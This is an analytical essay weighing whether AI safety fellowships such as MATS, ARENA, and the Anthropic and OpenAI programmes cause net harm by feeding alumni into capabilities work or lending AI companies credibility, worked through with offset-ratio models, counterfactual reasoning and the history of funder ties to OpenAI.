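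Some critics go further and distinguish alignment methods that work on today's models from methods that would still work on systems much more capable than people. In their view, work on the first kind counts as capabilities work, whatever the researcher intended, if it makes products good enough to deploy but never leads to the second kind. One commenter who had abandoned the extreme version of this view still thought that much of the work might backfire. An evaluator who agrees with the critics can't use any of the percentages above, because most of the disputed work is counted in the 78% or 80%.

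How safety work is defined can matter more than who answered the survey. Suppose that of 100 alumni, 80 work in safety and 10 in capabilities, and that 30 of the 80 are at AI companies (a made-up number). If half of the work those 30 do mainly improves the product, that half is equivalent to 15 full-time people. Counting it as capabilities work changes the ratio of safety to capabilities from 80:10 (8:1) to 65:25 (2.6:1).

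Programmes run by AI companies will make it harder to separate safety jobs from capabilities jobs. For the Anthropic fellowship starting in January 2027, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and "ML Systems & Performance". A person hired from either of the last two could easily end up doing work that looks much like capabilities research. Programmes could avoid some of the argument by publishing how many alumni work at each company and on each kind of team, with mixed jobs listed separately, so that readers could decide for themselves which jobs to count as safety work.

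### Where they would have gone otherwise

Even a perfect count of jobs would leave out what alumni would have done without the programme. Suppose 10 of 100 fellows now work on capabilities. If 25 would have done so anyway, the fellowship moved 15 people out of that work, but if two would have, it moved eight people in. None of the sources in the table can distinguish these cases, and the researcher behind the nine-programme dataset asked readers for ideas because he didn't know how to tell them apart.

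Participants' own accounts give only hints of where they would otherwise have worked. Neel Nanda told Bergal that he had been fairly sure he would go into finance by default. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research said in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that without Harvard's AI safety group he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do", which doesn't indicate where he would have worked. Bergal chose these people because they now do work she admires, so the accounts can't include anyone whom a programme led into pretraining.

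In the 2025 MATS survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, and 30 with strengthening their résumé. Both benefits would also help someone applying to a capabilities team.

ARENA's report has better evidence on the safety side. All six participants who finished with jobs had received their offers before the course began, so ARENA can't take credit for those hires. Two others were in hiring processes that resulted directly from attending. On average, participants thought that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks instead of five. If the course only saves them a month, it is responsible for about a month of whatever they do afterwards, whether that is good or bad. But one participant doubted they would have learned the material at all without the course's structure and motivation, and the course could be responsible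 for the whole career of someone like that.

The participants' backgrounds also help in judging the course's effect. Eight of the 26 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, and another eight were doctoral students. The cohort's fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Few participants seem to have been about to join an AI company, so any who end up in pretraining probably count against the course. Earlier cohorts had more mid-career software engineers, for whom the opposite may be true, so the sign of the effect could change from one intake to the next.

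In September 2026, MATS advertised for someone to build a proper record of what fellows go on to do and to have random samples of informed evaluators review the data. In the job description, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS acknowledges that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be" and says the standard should be counterfactual impact rather than raw counts of outcomes.

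An analyst could start by comparing MATS fellows with applicants the programme rejected. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and around 120 received offers. Applicants who narrowly missed out should resemble those who narrowly got in, so a difference in their jobs three years later would be a fair estimate of the fellowship's effect. Some rejected applicants will have joined other fellowships, which would make the comparison less clear. Reliably distinguishing a 10% rate of capabilities work from a 5% rate would also require more than 400 people in each group. One cohort is far too small for that, but MATS has application data going back to its fourth cohort, so the analyst could combine several.

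## How much harm to assign to an alumnus's capabilities work

If 5 to 10% of a technical fellowship's alumni go into capabilities work, a funder still has to decide how much harm each of them does. The funder can express this as an offset ratio, the number of additional capabilities researchers whose harm would cancel the benefit of one additional safety researcher. At a ratio of 10, an additional capabilities researcher does a tenth as much harm as an additional safety researcher does good, and at a ratio of 100, a hundredth as much.

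In 2023, MATS estimated that it would take 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers to cancel the work of one median safety researcher. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. MATS thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers. By its estimate, five would cancel the work of at most one safety researcher.

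The 2026 forum comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reported eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. Its writer raised the ratio to about 100, but thought 10 "isn't crazy". Both figures are guesses, given without a calculation. In another discussion, somebody guessed about 20, reasoning that field-building should at least not worsen the existing balance between safety and capabilities researchers.

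### The argument from neglectedness

The guesses rest mostly on the idea that safety is neglected. When few people work on a problem, much of the easy and valuable work is still undone, so one more person adds more than they would in a crowded field. A forum commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from 10 to 7 (10,500 to 1,500). The commenter thought it was very pessimistic to assume that half of the participants would go into capabilities.

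But a better balance lowers the risk only if risk depends on the balance. If it depends on the amount of capabilities work alone, the programme has made things 5% worse. A formula makes it easier to see what lies between these two cases. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an economic model of existential risk, discusses this one:

risk per year = constant × C^ε ÷ H^β

In the original, C is the production of consumer goods and H the production of safety, but the same formula can be tried with capabilities researchers as C and safety researchers as H. The exponents ε and β set how strongly risk responds to C and H. If they are equal, only the ratio of C to H matters. With both set to 1, the programme in the example lowers the risk by 30%. If β is zero, safety researchers have no effect on the risk, and the programme raises it. The programme leaves the risk unchanged when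 ε is about 8.3 times β.

For a single extra person, the offset ratio under this formula is (β ÷ ε) × (C ÷ H). With equal exponents and the commenter's numbers, it is exactly 10. A ratio of 100 would require 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, or risk that is ten times as sensitive to safety work as to capabilities work. The formula is, in the critique's words, "a vast simplification". Nobody knows the exponents, but anyone who states an offset ratio is implicitly assuming something about them.

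The ratio may be rising, since the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both funding and staff, according to 80,000 Hours. But if the exponents are equal and about 1,100 people work on safety, a ratio of 100 requires around 110,000 capabilities researchers.

MATS's two reasons also can't be multiplied together. Suppose nine in ten of the 10,000 capabilities researchers do work that has no bearing on dangerous AI. Then only 1,000 people do relevant capabilities work, the same number as in safety, and the ratio for each of them is 1. The average over all 10,000 is still 10. An alumnus who joins a pretraining team at a leading company is doing relevant work rather than image generation, so the average of 10 is wrong for him, and a ratio near 1 is easier to defend.

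The harm therefore depends heavily on the type of job. In its careers review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024), 80,000 Hours judges that building larger models with more data and computing power speeds up AI the most. It thinks that fine-tuning finished models and building applications have less effect, although good products attract investment that pays for the next model.

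### When the amount matters more than the balance

An older model gives almost the opposite answer. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) describes two research thresholds. The first is the amount of research needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The second is the amount needed to make such a system "friendly", meaning that it has values people would favour. If the world reaches the AGI threshold first, the AI will be unfriendly.

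In their example, AGI needs 200 more units of research and friendliness needs 2,000. A safety project then does harm if its leakage ratio, the units of AGI research it produces for every unit of safety research, is above 0.1. An invented rat simulation with a ratio of 0.17 would do harm even though it produces some safety research, while a mathematics paper with a ratio of 0.09 would not.

If everyone produces the same amount of research, this means that one capabilities researcher cancels out the work of ten safety researchers. The offset ratio is 0.1, a hundredth of what the neglectedness argument gives for the invented numbers. One reader objected that safety may need less research than AGI, because researchers might only have to find a way to hand the problem over to an advanced system. If safety needed half as much, the ratio would be 2.

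The two approaches differ mainly in how much they assume is known about the research needed. Gooen and Shovelain's example assumes that the amounts needed for safety and for AGI are both known. If safety needs ten times as much research as AGI and is getting a tenth as much, a project split evenly between the two falls far short. Suppose instead that each unit of capabilities research requires an unknown amount of safety research, anywhere from a hundredth of a unit to ten units, with each tenfold range equally likely. With 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, the chance that the safety work is sufficient is about 33%. If 500 people join each side, it rises to about 38%. On this view, any project helps if its ratio of safety to capabilities work is higher than the rest of the world's. One forum writer who reasoned this way concluded that a half-safety, half-capabilities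 project is worthwhile if everyone else devotes only 3% of their effort to safety.

Uncertainty seems the more reasonable assumption, and it favours the neglectedness argument. But a commenter on the forum post pointed out that doing a little less harm than average is still harmful. Another commenter thought that 100 capabilities researchers might cause a catastrophe before 10,000 safety researchers had worked out how to prevent it. This could easily happen if safety depends on work that takes years however many people do it, such as passing laws or research in which each step builds on the last.

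*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) finds that, in its simplest model, speeding up all technology equally never increases the total risk of catastrophe, because the world spends less time at each dangerous stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result doesn't cover speeding up only some technologies, which is what an alumnus on a pretraining team does. In their counterexample, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks as 1 ÷ (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. That factor represents safety measures that improve at the same rate regardless of how fast technology grows. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 14% if technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but zero if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5.

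This is an extreme case, chosen to make a point, and slowing down isn't automatically safer. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) finds that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero, and may be high, because some risky technology already exists. 80,000 Hours adds that if computing power keeps accumulating while AI research slows, progress could be more abrupt when it resumes, leaving less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A funder who finds these arguments persuasive should assign less harm to a capabilities job, but they concern the pace of the whole field and provide little evidence about one engineer's effect.

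### Ninety alumni

Suppose a programme has 90 alumni, with 80 in safety jobs and 10 in capabilities jobs, matching the count of eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. Suppose also that none of them would have had those jobs without the programme, and that each safety job does one unit of good. The programme then does more harm than good only if each capabilities job does more than eight units of harm.

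Now suppose that 64 of the 80 would have found safety jobs anyway, so only 16 are additional. If all ten capabilities jobs are still additional, the threshold falls from 8 to 1.6.

| Offset ratio | Harm of one capabilities job | Net benefit with 80 additional safety jobs | Net benefit with 16 additional safety jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 79.9 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 79 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 78 | 14 |
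| 1 | 1 | 70 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −20 | −84 |

If the ratio is 5 or more, capabilities work by alumni hardly matters, because it removes at most an eighth of the programme's benefit. At a ratio of 1, the programme is still worth having, but in the right-hand column it loses well over half of its value, and a funder might prefer another option. Only someone who believes in something like the two finishing lines should conclude that the programme does net harm.

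The column with 16 may be too harsh because it discounts the good, but not the harm, for what would have happened anyway. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its participants would have worked in AI or machine learning regardless. The median participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. If eight of the ten people in capabilities jobs would have had such jobs anyway, two are additional and the threshold returns to 8. But "AI or machine learning" includes much harmless work. A student who would otherwise have built fraud detection software for a bank, but who trains frontier models after the fellowship, is an additional capabilities researcher even though he would have worked in AI either way.

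MATS also tried to keep out people who mainly wanted a career in AI. It paid much less than an industry internship, advertised mostly within the AI safety community, and required applicants to know the basics of the subject. These measures presumably helped, but mentoring from researchers at leading AI companies will attract some ambitious people even with a low stipend.

### The company would have hired someone else

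A company that doesn't hire a particular alumnus will usually hire another applicant. If that person would have done 90% as much, the alumnus adds only the remaining 10% to the company's work, and the harm assigned to him falls by a factor of ten.

80,000 Hours thinks this argument "isn't that strong". A job offer is some evidence that the person will do the job better than the next candidate. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case an extra good applicant means more work gets done. The rejected candidate may also join a rival and displace somebody there, and so on, until someone leaves the industry or a company hires one more person than it had planned. The total increase in capabilities work is probably less than one person's output but well above the 10% gain at the first company.

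Alumni may also be unusually hard to replace. MATS accepts a small fraction of applicants, then gives them months of practice with a mentor. A selective programme that trains its participants well produces better safety researchers, but it also increases the harm done by each alumnus who goes into capabilities.

People in safety jobs are replaceable too, though probably less so. 80,000 Hours reports that safety vacancies can attract hundreds of applicants, but that the best applicant is often much better than the second best, and that some organisations struggle to fill a post at all. Suppose substitutes would have done half of the work in the ten capabilities jobs and a fifth of the work in the 16 additional safety jobs. The harm then equals that of five jobs and the benefit that of 12.8, so the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.6. If talent is scarcer at the companies than at the safety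 organisations, the threshold falls.

### When AI systems do much of the work

AI systems now do much of the engineering at leading AI companies, and OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. It is unclear whether this makes an individual capabilities researcher more or less harmful. If computing power limits progress, another employee mostly competes with colleagues for it and adds little. If good judgement is the limit, someone who directs a hundred AI agents may add far more than a researcher could in 2023.

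The same is true of safety researchers, so the offset ratio depends on which kind of work companies automate first. If AI systems take over capabilities research while safety research still needs people, an extra person is worth much more in safety and the ratio rises. It falls if safety research is automated first. Automation also makes headcounts a poor measure of neglectedness. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the headcount ratio is 10, but if the capabilities researchers have a hundred times as much computing power to run AI researchers on, the imbalance in research effort could be far greater.

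### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Alumni in safety jobs can also contribute to capabilities, as the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback did. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says there is a lot of controversy about which research does.

Including Gooen and Shovelain's leakage ratio in the example of the 90 alumni lowers the threshold. If each of the 80 safety jobs also produces an eighth of a capabilities job's worth of progress, together they contribute as much to capabilities as the ten alumni who work on capabilities full-time, and the threshold falls from 8 to 4. If each produces half a job's worth, the total, including those ten, is 50 jobs' worth and the threshold is 1.6. With only 16 additional safety jobs at the same leakage ratio, the threshold is about 0.9, so the programme would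 do net harm even at an offset ratio of 1.

This means leakage could be a bigger problem than alumni leaving safety. A programme could cut the number of alumni in capabilities from ten to five and gain less than it would by steering the other 80 away from the research that leaks most. It could also advise them on what to publish. Gooen and Shovelain point out that leakage matters only if the results reach whoever eventually builds AGI, so safety organisations could share sensitive findings among themselves. That wouldn't help when alumni work on safety at a company trying to build AGI, because the company already has their results.

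### What safety-minded staff can do inside a company

An alumnus in a capabilities job might do some good by influencing colleagues, exposing wrongdoing, moving to a more useful job later, or giving away his salary. If any of these happens often enough, the net harm is smaller than the offset ratio suggests. The evidence for them is mostly anecdotal.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, publicly and privately, and that OpenAI responded with meaningful clarifications and commitments. This shows that staff can sometimes change what a company does, but influencing its political activities is different from influencing the design of its next model, and the employees may have had no connection with any safety programme. In its earlier review, 80,000 Hours advised against taking a job mainly to influence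 a company's culture, because it thought complaints and resignations would often make no difference and could backfire.

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees come to share their colleagues' views for social reasons. In a forum debate about safety jobs at AI companies, one person guessed that capabilities researchers would take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. His opponent asked when these worried people would start to resist, if not now.

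Only insiders can disclose what a company is hiding. Several safety-focused employees resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024, but a resignation doesn't necessarily tell outsiders much. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. The episode is better evidence that a company can buy silence than that disclosure makes AI safer, although it suggests that companies respond to embarrassment.

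Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo are good examples of later moves. Leung led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo did policy research at OpenAI, then founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. 80,000 Hours says there are dozens of cases of current and former AI company staff using their position to shape AI, but doesn't say how many people had the chance and did nothing. Leung and Kokotajlo worked on governance and policy, so their careers are weak evidence about what someone on a pretraining team will do.

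At a high offset ratio, few people would have to move from capabilities to safety to make up for the harm done by the whole group. If the ratio is 10, ten capabilities careers do as much harm as one safety career does good. One person in ten would then make up for the whole group by leaving early and having a full career's worth of impact in safety. At a ratio of 1, at least half of the ten would have to do so. The usual pay arrangements reward people for staying in their jobs, at least for the first few years, and 80,000 Hours has found that some people stay longer than they think they should.

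Donations are the easiest of these benefits to quantify, and a programme could ask its alumni about them. An alumna who gave away $100,000 a year would cover the stipends of five MATS fellows, though not their housing or computing. But 80,000 Hours mentions donation only as a possibility and gives no figures for what employees donate. Until programmes collect such figures, a funder should probably count donations by alumni in capabilities jobs as zero, or at most a small amount.

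### The objection to alignment work itself

The critics who count much of today's alignment research as capabilities work would reject the division into 80 good jobs and ten bad ones. One worried that companies would always deploy AI at 110% of what their alignment methods can handle. Better methods would then lead to bolder deployment without ever closing the gap.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post about whether to join a leading AI company, extends the objection to safety teams generally. Its author doubts that one more researcher would noticeably improve the odds, even one who resisted the pressures of the job. If the company did make an important discovery about alignment, its staff might be legally barred from sharing it. The author also thinks that companies spend most of their resources on making superintelligent systems work and far too little on making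 them safe. If the critics are right about half of the safety jobs in the example, 40 people do good and 50 do harm. The threshold is then 0.8, and the programme does net harm at an offset ratio of 1.

On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that he could imagine safety research having no effect on capabilities only in a secret laboratory with enormous resources and perfectly loyal staff, which he thought would be very hard to achieve. He also doubted that delaying ChatGPT by a year or two would have helped much, because so few people were working on safety at the time. And he argued that a company whose product is both safer and nearly as good as the best gives regulators and insurers a standard to hold its rivals to. But he called the race between companies "very reckless" and thought that slowing it down was ultimately a job for governments.

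His point about ChatGPT gets weaker as the field grows. A year's delay now would give more than a thousand people another year to work on safety, and they have better models to study than anyone had in 2022. The argument about safer products depends on customers accepting a slightly worse product if it is safer, and Kidd conceded that nobody currently wants anything worse than the best model.

A related difficulty for the critics is that a company has strong reason to pay for alignment work that makes its product easier to sell, and would probably have found someone to do it without the fellowship. In that case the alumnus is responsible for little of the harm or the good. A funder should most want its alumni to take jobs that a company has no commercial reason to create, such as looking for evidence that its next model is too dangerous to release.

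## Whether programmes give AI companies credibility, staff and founders

Counting alumni by job misses most of the ways a safety fellowship can help AI companies. A company can gain even if every alumnus it hires does useful safety research, because it learns whom to hire and starts to look like a respectable employer to people who might otherwise have stayed away. Occasionally, someone from the safety community also starts an AI company.

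### What a fellowship certifies

*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that alumni in the 2025 MATS survey credited the programme with better skills (32 people), stronger résumés (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). It concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. That is true only if résumés, connections and references are added together, and their total of 75 mentions surely counts some people more than once. Skills were the largest single item.

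If MATS teaches Ruth, the invented outbreak modeller, to run better experiments, it adds research capacity. If it instead gives her a credential for skills she already had, it adds capacity only when her employer would otherwise have hired someone worse or left the post empty. Ryan Kidd's description of safety managers who have vacancies but few good enough candidates suggests that this happens fairly often.

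The way MATS selects fellows helps explain why the credential is also useful to capabilities teams. For the experimental track in summer 2026, MATS gave each applicant who passed the first screening a composite score, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Half of the technical part was machine-learning engineering, and the rest was software engineering and mathematics. A pretraining team would want much the same skills. The score didn't include commitment to safety, although applicants described their motivation at an earlier stage and mentors made the final choice. MATS on a résumé is therefore strong evidence of a person's ability but weaker evidence that they want to work on safety.

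Applicants also learn about the company, but from an unrepresentative sample of its staff. A fellow who spends twelve weeks with a thoughtful safety researcher at a large AI company may conclude that the company is thoughtful, even though she has met one of its most safety-minded employees and possibly nobody who decides when to release a model.

### Fellowships that companies run

Anthropic and OpenAI now run safety fellowships. When Anthropic launched its programme, it said that safety research needed a broader pool of people and that many talented engineers were unsure how to move into it. The fellowship is also a long job trial. Anthropic wrote in its advertisement for the October 2025 round that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". Applicants took a 90-minute coding test, sat a 55-minute technical interview and spent five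 hours on a take-home project. Those accepted worked for two months, with a possible four-month extension. In August 2025, an Anthropic researcher wrote that the fellowship was probably the company's main recruiting pipeline for safety roles, alongside MATS.

This kind of trial is expensive. For the rounds starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $127,000 per fellow. If two in five fellows get a job offer, as in earlier rounds, the company spends about $317,000 per offer. Much of this money pays for research rather than recruitment, since most fellows produce a paper. But when a company hires someone like Ruth from MATS, philanthropists have already paid for most of the trial. A funder who dislikes this subsidy could ask companies to pay a fee for each fellow they hire.

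A company-run fellowship may still depend on organisations that philanthropists built. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, managed applications and interviews for Anthropic's 2026 rounds and runs the workspace where the Berkeley fellows sit. OpenAI (2026) announced its own fellowship that April, also offering desks at Constellation and giving a Constellation email address for questions. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal lists Constellation among her team's biggest grantees. The companies presumably pay for these services, so the grants may not subsidise them directly. But the companies gain access to a workspace that safety researchers already trust, which would have been slow and difficult for them to build.

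OpenAI's fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors but have no access to internal systems. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports pay of $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, so the two rivals offer nearly the same terms.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the fellowship a few hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to one of these teams, superalignment, in 2023 and closed the team in May 2024. It closed the other, AGI Readiness, that October and disbanded a third, Mission Alignment, in February 2026.

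OpenAI must have begun planning the fellowship before the article appeared, because nobody arranges mentors, desks and an application system in a few hours. At most, the article affected when OpenAI announced it. The Next Web makes the better criticism that the programme directs outsiders towards safety questions without restoring any of the teams that the company closed. An outsider with no internal access can't examine a model before its release or object at a meeting. If officials or recruits treat the fellowship as a substitute for those teams, OpenAI gains more credibility than the work justifies.

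The wider community also helps spread a good impression. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board lists both programmes, Anthropic's as *AI Safety Fellow* and OpenAI's as *Safety Fellowship*. The Anthropic entry offers "direct high impact on an important cause". In a discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, someone complained that 80,000 Hours' job board took readers straight to the AI companies' advertisements, where they could apply and join "unprepared". 80,000 Hours has published long arguments for and against such jobs, but someone who sees a listing may never read them and will take the listing itself as a recommendation.

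### One paper in six

Whether a fellowship deserves its good reputation depends partly on what its fellows work on. In August 2025, a forum user objected that two papers from the latest round of Anthropic's fellowship were not primarily about safety. One showed that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason about it for longer. It had a section on alignment but was mostly about general performance. The other described a way to train a model on tasks for which nobody has supplied correct answers. According to its abstract, the method could improve the training of leading models.

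The second paper caused more disagreement. Its defenders saw it as research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, and said the method had improved scores on tests of truthfulness and helpfulness. The critic replied that the truthfulness test really measured whether a model knew the answers to questions that people often get wrong. The critic also objected that the method worked by making a model's answers consistent with one another, since a model with bad goals can be consistent too.

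Another user wasn't troubled if about a sixth of projects ended up not being primarily about safety and another sixth served both safety and capabilities. He argued that research often changes direction, and that fellows who had worked for months on a safety project should be able to publish what they found. He also thought that investment in capabilities was about 30 times investment in safety, so a small contribution to capabilities from these projects would hardly matter.

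Each of the two one-sixth figures appears to represent one paper out of six from a single round, not a survey result. The same user later wrote that "at least 4/6" of the research was aimed at safety, and put his own estimate at about 5.25 out of six. If the six papers were a random sample of the programme's output, one in six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The six papers are also old. Anthropic now reports more than 200 fellows, over 65% of whom have published work from the fellowship, so someone could classify a much larger set of papers without the company's help.

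The two sides then argued over whether this was "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing. One side took the word to imply bad faith, and they knew some of the researchers and were sure that they sincerely cared about safety. The other side replied that most misleading research comes from people who have rationalised what their employer rewards, and compared this research with a tobacco company's research on cigarette safety. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this, because a misleading label can make a company look safer than it is whether or not anybody meant it to.

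### Has anyone measured legitimation?

In a 2024 conference paper that came up in the dispute, Dan Hendrycks and others call a benchmark safetywashed if it is advertised as a test of safety but its scores closely follow a model's general ability. A developer can then report progress on safety by building a more capable model. Fellowships could usefully check their fellows' benchmarks for this problem, but the check wouldn't show whether a good score led anyone to take a job at the company or vote for a weaker law.

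There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much credibility an AI company gains from a safety fellowship. The effect on recruitment would be fairly easy to estimate. Researchers could show each machine-learning graduate one of two advertisements for the same capabilities job, identical except that one mentions the company's safety fellowship, and compare how many in each group want to apply. This would miss slower effects on reputation.

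Until somebody does this, a made-up example gives a sense of scale. Suppose an AI company hires 500 capabilities researchers a year, 1% more than it would without its reputation for safety, and one fellowship accounts for a tenth of that reputation. The fellowship is then responsible for about half an extra researcher a year. This is small compared with the several alumni of a large cohort who might take capabilities jobs themselves, so an evaluator could reasonably leave it out unless she thinks reputation matters far more to recruits than the example assumes.

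The size of the effect on officials is harder to bound, because a single decision, such as whether to require outside testing before a model's release, could matter more than hundreds of hires. If a company's fellowship makes officials more willing to trust the company's own tests, the harm could be large. But researchers from the same fellowship may be the people who explain to officials why they shouldn't trust those tests. The evidence doesn't show whether the overall effect is helpful or harmful.

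### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote about legitimacy in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, was to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

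Open Philanthropy thought a leading AI developer could benefit safety research by making it more respected and by offering better careers to people who wanted to do it. This was sensible when many machine-learning researchers thought the subject eccentric. But OpenAI might also gain credibility from having a funder known for its concern about AI risk on its board, and Open Philanthropy's published reasoning doesn't consider this.

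The grant write-up also does not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI. Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It therefore saw these activities, which critics now consider the harm, as qualifications. The closest it came to discussing a danger was noting an earlier disagreement with OpenAI about whether distributing AI widely would make the world safer.

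Open Philanthropy may have considered acceleration privately, since it warned that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the grant's size. OpenAI also had significant funding from elsewhere, which limits how much $10 million a year could have sped it up. That funding doesn't defend the grant against the concern about legitimation, though, because if OpenAI had less need for the money, more of the grant's effect must have come from the relationship.

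Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI, which lets readers judge how independent the grant decision was. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before it was published. This is an ordinary courtesy to a grantee, but it makes the explanation less likely to criticise OpenAI.

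*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued at the time that if OpenAI presented ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, it would draw attention and money away from people working on the real problem and make it harder for safety organisations to raise funds. The prediction about funding looks wrong, since Bergal's team alone gave away over $150 million in 2025. The worry about attention looks more justified, given how many safety researchers now work for companies racing to build superintelligence.

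Open Philanthropy planned to decide on renewal by asking whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. This was a good test, because a serious answer would have had to account for acceleration. Someone who later searched for a published review found neither a review nor any further grants to OpenAI. The funder may have reached an unfavourable verdict, or OpenAI may just have stopped needing donations, since it created a profit-making arm in 2019. In a later interview, Karnofsky said that the board seat was meant to help with governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance.

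### Did the safety community found the AI companies?

The largest indirect effect anyone attributes to field-building is the existence of the leading AI companies. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that, "loosely construed", DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from earlier efforts to build up work on existential risk. The commenter thought that if these companies count, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far, but was unsure whether they should count.

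The link is strongest for Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with the leadership and promised to put safety first. Several of them had already done a great deal to advance AI capabilities. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He became interested in language models partly for safety reasons, because he wanted a system that people could correct and talk to about their values. According to a book by the journalist Karen Hao, he then argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe before competitors caught up.

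This criticism applies mainly to books, online writing, friendships and a few early grants, such as the one in 2017, not to today's programmes. MATS, for example, ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22, when all three companies already existed. For a funder, this history is evidence about what a community worried about AI can lead to, but only weak evidence about what a twelve-week fellowship does.

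The size of the harm depends on whether somebody else would have built the same systems nearly as soon. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design that GPT models use, so other companies already had the main idea. But Hao reports that even after GPT-3, Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only when ChatGPT alarmed them. She concludes that no other company or investor put unlimited money into scaling before then. One critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That is only a guess, but Hao's account makes it hard to say that the acceleration was negligible.

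### What the symmetry argument proves

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly has to count benefits the same way. He argued that if the movement is responsible for the companies, it also deserves credit for a long public record of concern about AI, and for being one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about it. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the acceleration. Bergal agreed. Her intuition was that a world without the movement would be worse off, because it would face the same risks "more blindly" and with less time for useful preparation.

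Slower AI development could leave less time to prepare, because the useful time starts only when people take the problem seriously. Suppose that with the movement, dangerous AI arrives in year 20 and serious preparation begins in year 5, which leaves 15 years. Without it, dangerous AI arrives in year 23 but serious preparation begins in year 18, which leaves only five. The movement has then added ten years of preparation, even though it brought the danger forward by three. If preparation would have begun in year 6 without the movement, there would have been 17 years to prepare, so the movement has shortened preparation by two years.

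The argument depends on how much later the concern would have come without the movement. Some of it would surely have come anyway. Timnit Gebru, who was not part of the movement, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models and lost her job at Google over it. But her paper was mostly about harms already visible, and few people outside the movement were then working on how to control systems more capable than humans. A fair account would credit the movement with much of the early work on this problem, but not with everything officials and the public have learned since ChatGPT's release.

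The symmetry argument proves that the original claim is incomplete, because anyone who counts a long causal chain from a reading group to OpenAI must also count an equally long one from the same group to a government's AI safety institute. It doesn't prove that the benefits are larger than the harms. Habryka himself found it "pretty plausible" that field-building has been strongly negative so far, even with both sides counted. Bergal reaches a more favourable conclusion because she also judges that the acceleration didn't take away much time that the world would have used well. People who disagree with that judgement can accept the symmetry argument and still think that the movement did net harm.

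Even when an evaluation treats harms and benefits symmetrically, each effect needs its own counterfactual, so the discounts may differ. If rivals would have built large language models two years later without the movement, and nobody else would have started serious alignment research for ten years, then the movement brought large language models forward by two years and alignment research by ten.

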